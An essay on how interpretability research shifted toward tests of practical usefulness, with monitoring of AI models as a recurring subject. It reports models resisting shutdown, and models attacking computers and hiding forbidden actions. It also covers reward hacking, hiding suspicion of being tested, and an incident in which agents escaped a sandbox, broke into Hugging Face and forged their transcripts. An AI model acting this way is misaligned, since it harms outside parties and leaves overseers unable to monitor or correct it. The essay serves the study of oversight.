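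That explanation may not cover every model. Another group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

The DeepMind team's main example of what had gone wrong was its own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For much of 2024 it had tried to make SAEs rebuild a model's activations more accurately from fewer features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be or what a smaller error would make possible. The researchers say they learned far more from practical tests, such as one in which SAEs did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests. They now want ambitious reverse engineering, too, to be judged by its "empirical payoffs on tasks".

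The DeepMind team's standard is very close to the MIT group's, but looser in two ways. The team thinks that anyone who proposes a new method must compare it with baselines, but that someone who offers an explanation may only need to confirm a nontrivial prediction. Casper would call the second kind of work basic science, two tiers below useful engineering. The team also lets its researchers follow their curiosity for about two weeks, after which they should look for a task that confirms what they have found.

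The team is also stricter than a benchmark would be, because it wants to keep checking whether each task still tracks the distant goal, and to replace the task if it doesn't. For example, a lie detector that only flags cases where a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss a strategic lie. Rechecking tasks is a sensible response to the objection that metrics can replace understanding, but it relies on researchers being willing to drop a test they are doing well on.

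### Anthropic's reasons

In April 2025, Amodei still hoped that researchers could understand the inner workings of AI systems before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful. Twenty months later, Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had moved to work that would be useful sooner. The reasons had little to do with interpretability methods losing comparisons with other methods.

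The main rival to interpretability, reading what models write, may be getting worse. Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and similar concerns about Claude. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability.

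Casper's standard is whether a tool beats the baseline, and Lindsey's first argument is that the baseline is getting worse. If so, a monitor that reads activations could perform worse than one that reads text this year and better next year without improving. That is a legitimate reason to invest early, but it is a forecast, and developers could test it by running both monitors on the same incidents. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors in production that are based on tools that translate activations into text, although they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

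Anthropic's team also works less strictly than DeepMind's. In its post, the DeepMind team describes Lindsey's group as following its curiosity until it finds something, then using an objective task as a final check. Lindsey is wary of focusing on such tasks earlier. The DeepMind team considers the group unusually successful, but attributes this partly to good judgement and partly to being among the first to examine each new Claude model. Researchers without those advantages may need more discipline.

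### What the new measures test

University researchers have been moving in the same direction. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that the field lacks good criteria more than it lacks methods. They call interpretability work actionable if it leads people to do something outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have done, such as changing a model's training data or overruling its diagnosis.

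A method can meet this definition without being competitive with simpler alternatives. An SAE might count as actionable because it led an engineer to a fault in the data, even if a keyword search would have found the fault in a minute. Orgad and colleagues address this in their evaluation criteria. They object to "grading on a curve", where researchers compare interpretability methods only with each other, and they want new methods to beat prompting and fine-tuning. They also ask whether a result carries over to other models and whether changing one behaviour leaves others unchanged.

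Their standard has broader aims than Casper's because it counts anything that improves a model's performance, whereas the top tier of his scheme requires a net benefit to safety.

Researchers have few professional reasons to meet either standard. Orgad and colleagues complain that a paper can get into a conference on the novelty of its method alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". Their paper grew partly out of a workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML 2025, a major machine learning conference. For 21.8% of submissions to the workshop, at least one reviewer explicitly complained that the work wasn't actionable enough. The share would probably be higher at events not devoted to the subject. But the figure includes papers that drew only one such complaint, and it doesn't measure whether anyone had used the results.

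The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues presented at the same conference, does measure results. It has two parts:

- Circuit localisation. A method has to find the parts of a model that carry out a task. It scores well if the model still behaves as before when only those parts work normally.
- Causal variable localisation. A method has to find where a model keeps some intermediate value, such as the digit carried in an addition. The test replaces that part of the activations with the same part from another input and checks whether the answer changes as it should.

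Orgad and colleagues point out that researchers previously had no common way to compare methods in these two areas. MIB therefore addresses one of the MIT group's complaints, that every paper invents its own measure. A shared task at a 2025 workshop on language models then invited other teams to improve on the benchmark's first results, much as the MIT group had done with its trojans.

But both parts of MIB test faithfulness, so passing is little evidence that an engineer should use a tool. A circuit could get a perfect score and still not help anyone repair the model. The benchmark can still expose a weak tool. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons at locating variables, which is a bad sign for a tool that is supposed to find the right concepts.

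| Measure | What a method has to do | Must it compete with methods from outside interpretability? |
|---|---|---|
| MIB, circuits | Find the parts of a model that perform a task | No |
| MIB, variables | Find where a model keeps an intermediate value | No |
| AxBench, steering | Make a model write about a chosen concept | Yes, with prompting and fine-tuning |
| AuditBench | Help an investigator find a hidden behaviour | Yes, with chat and other black-box tools |
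| Orgad and colleagues' checklist | Support a better decision or a better model | Yes, but it is advice and not a test |

The research organisation Transluce plans to go further by training a model on tests of usefulness. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes the planned model, which would answer questions about other models, such as whether one has a hidden objective. It would learn from a large collection of experiments on the model under study, then practise on many oversight tasks with answers that the trainers can verify. Its success will depend on whether skill at questions with known answers carries over to questions without known answers, a difficulty that planted trojans also raise.

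### Internal tools in real audits

Developers publish a long report, called a system card, on the abilities and risks of each major model. Several recent cards from Anthropic include work with the model's internals. DeepMind's team most admires the example concerning Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

Anthropic had put the model in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it to misbehave. It never did, but in more than 80% of them it said it suspected a test. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the researchers looked for directions in the activations that might represent this suspicion. Some were as simple as the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and those for "The following is a real scenario". They then pushed the model's activations away from these directions while it worked through the scenarios. The model voiced less suspicion, and with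 some of the directions it misbehaved up to 8% or 9% of the time.

If a model misbehaves in 8% of such scenarios, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 100 of them is

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02%

So the largest effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it was the largest of several, and most settings gave rates between 0 and 5%. If the true rate were 2%, a run of 100 trials would have no occurrences about 13% of the time.

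The researchers made some of the comparisons Casper would have wanted. Pushing the activations in random directions had neither effect, so the misbehaviour wasn't just a result of disturbing the model. SAEs did no better than the simple directions, despite the work that had gone into them. The obvious alternative was to write more realistic tests, but DeepMind's team thinks this is very hard, partly because models can recognise text that another model wrote. The team couldn't think of any other method it expected to work better.

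DeepMind's team says that the evaluation had broken and that interpretability researchers fixed it. Anthropic was more cautious. Even in the worst setting, its model misbehaved no more than its predecessor, which had done so about 11% of the time, and the company thought that noticing a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles. DeepMind's team also mentions that the direction for suspicion might contain concepts related to misbehaviour, which could have caused the bad behaviour directly. The team doubts this, but the random directions don't rule it out.

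The researchers used the model's internals mainly to control it, so the method wasn't mechanistic interpretability by DeepMind's definitions. They needed access to the activations and a good guess about where to look, but they didn't need to explain how the model recognised a test.

In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in English, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A monitor that only looks for stated suspicion would miss these cases. The team checked its findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. These checks are good evidence that the descriptions were right, but they don't show that the autoencoders were the best way to detect the problem. Changing the prompt is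 a black-box method, so an auditor who already suspected the problem might have detected it without the autoencoders.

Anthropic used internal tools on a much larger scale for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Its system card has a section on white-box analysis, including the monitoring of activations in transcripts from the model's training. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the card, the system worked like this:

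1. It identified SAE features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating).
2. It took samples of transcripts at intervals during the later stages of training.
3. It flagged the transcripts where these features were in the top 1% of their usual activity.
4. It grouped the flagged transcripts and kept those with worrying behaviour.

Another summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, lists features for "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" among those the SAE learned. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* reports that Mythos Preview cheated on a training task and that descriptions of its activations showed it considering how to avoid detection.

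This is a sensible use of SAEs, since nobody can read every transcript and the features help readers decide where to start. The natural baseline is a language model that reads the same transcripts and flags anything suspicious. A list of disturbing episodes isn't evidence that the SAE did better, because the last step kept transcripts in which something worrying had happened, and a careful reader might have found many of them too. The SAE could still be worth having if it was cheaper or caught different cases, but checking this would require a count of what each method found and missed.

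### An investigation that relied on transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry, who builds probes and would like investigators to use them, searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none. OpenAI's 51-page report didn't contain them either. The outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written.

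The case shows how far internal tools are from being standard equipment, even at a leading developer after a serious incident. It doesn't show that the tools would have failed, because METR couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

The incident also provides evidence for both sides of the argument about baselines. OpenAI says that its usual monitor, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running. If so, the simpler method would have been enough. But the agents had studied how to alter their own transcripts, and METR found successful forgeries, all of them small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR couldn't rule out having missed better ones. An agent can't falsify its activations just by editing a file, although Henry notes that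 other researchers have trained models to evade a probe completely.

### Those who want more, and those who want less

Within days of DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao responded with a defence of ambitious interpretability, and the computer scientist David Bau with a defence of curiosity. Orgad and colleagues summarise Bau as arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will eventually lead to useful insights. Orgad and colleagues don't disagree, and say they only want researchers to keep track of usefulness, not to abandon everything that isn't useful.

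In the comments on the DeepMind post, Ngo repeated his objection to demanding a plan from researchers in advance, and also objected to demanding results within ten years. He considers mechanistic interpretability one of only two robustly good areas of AI safety, so he sees a move away from its original goal as a real loss. Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more modest steps. The DeepMind researchers who wrote the post say their team is divided over how much open-ended work to do. They still expect the field to do too much of it, because many researchers enjoy it, but they find it hard to tell whether too many people are working on ambitious reverse engineering in particular.

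The startup Goodfire claims that ambitious interpretability is already succeeding, and said in a recent essay that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. If this is right, the DeepMind team may have given up too soon. But Henry points out that Goodfire bases its numbers on "preliminary audits" and describes its one example from a trillion-weight model as "a hand-picked slice". Casper would expect results obtained under these conditions to look impressive but be the least informative.

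Companies evidently have reasons to invest in interpretability other than its record against baselines. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or working with it. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had led the study of curve detectors that Casper used as an example of an easy target.

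In a May 2025 article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, and that nobody should expect to explain their behaviour from the bottom up. Like Casper, they cited the field's poor results after years of investment. But they blamed the goal itself and recommended starting from patterns of activation across many neurons, while Casper mostly blamed the way researchers worked and still wanted them to automate the search for mechanisms.

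The Sonnet 4.5 case fits their recommendation well, since a direction derived from two sentences worked as well as anything obtained from the SAEs. The DeepMind team also uses the case to argue for simple methods. A standard based on usefulness can show that such a direction works, but not whether a deeper explanation is impossible or just unfinished.

### How much credit the MIT group deserves

The documents behind the change acknowledge Casper. The DeepMind post thanks him for comments on a draft, lists him among nine people who made its points earlier and influenced its authors, and names him as one of three people outside the big AI companies who had argued for broadly the same approach. Orgad and colleagues cite one of his 2023 posts for the claim that weak evaluation holds back practical tools, and give his latent adversarial training as an example of interpretability leading to a better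 training method.

The group's criticism clearly reached the people it was aimed at. Nanda and Lindsey, who announced the changes at DeepMind and Anthropic, had both worked with Casper on the 2025 review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues. So had Heimersheim and Rumbelow, who had entered the MIT group's contests.

It is less clear that Casper's argument changed the team's minds. Nanda had known the argument for well over two years when his team announced its new approach, and the team had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs by the kind of measure Casper had warned about. Its own explanation for the change emphasises that SAEs then did badly on practical tasks, while language models began to show behaviour, such as recognising when they are being tested, that made better tasks possible. In the post, the team also credits Shah, a colleague at DeepMind, with having been right about many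 of these points long before the rest of the team.

The idea had other advocates. The nine people on DeepMind's list include Greenblatt, Marks, Potts and Been Kim, whose 2017 paper with Doshi-Velez had called for tests on real tasks. Orgad and colleagues also cite Krishnan's earlier philosophical argument. Without the MIT group, the field would still have had the idea and the disappointing results. Lindsey's reasons for Anthropic's shift are even further from the group's critique, since they concern what new models do and how hard they are becoming to monitor.

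Researchers probably changed their minds mainly because methods failed tests, and Casper and others had probably helped to establish beforehand which tests would count. DeepMind's researchers gave SAEs a lower priority after ordinary probes beat them, which is how the MIT group had said people should respond. A team that cared only about reconstructing activations could have treated that result as a side issue. This influence is modest and impossible to measure. The group's experiments seem to have had less effect than its argument. The newer tests mostly involve hidden behaviours in language models. They share the basic design of the trojan studies, but security researchers had been planting backdoors long before either.

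Casper was working mainly on other problems by the time the companies adopted something like his standard. Latent adversarial training and the later experiments on altering models didn't require explaining a mechanism, and at Harvard he focuses on safeguards and governance. The move is consistent with his advice to interpretability researchers since 2023 to choose a problem first and use whatever works on it.
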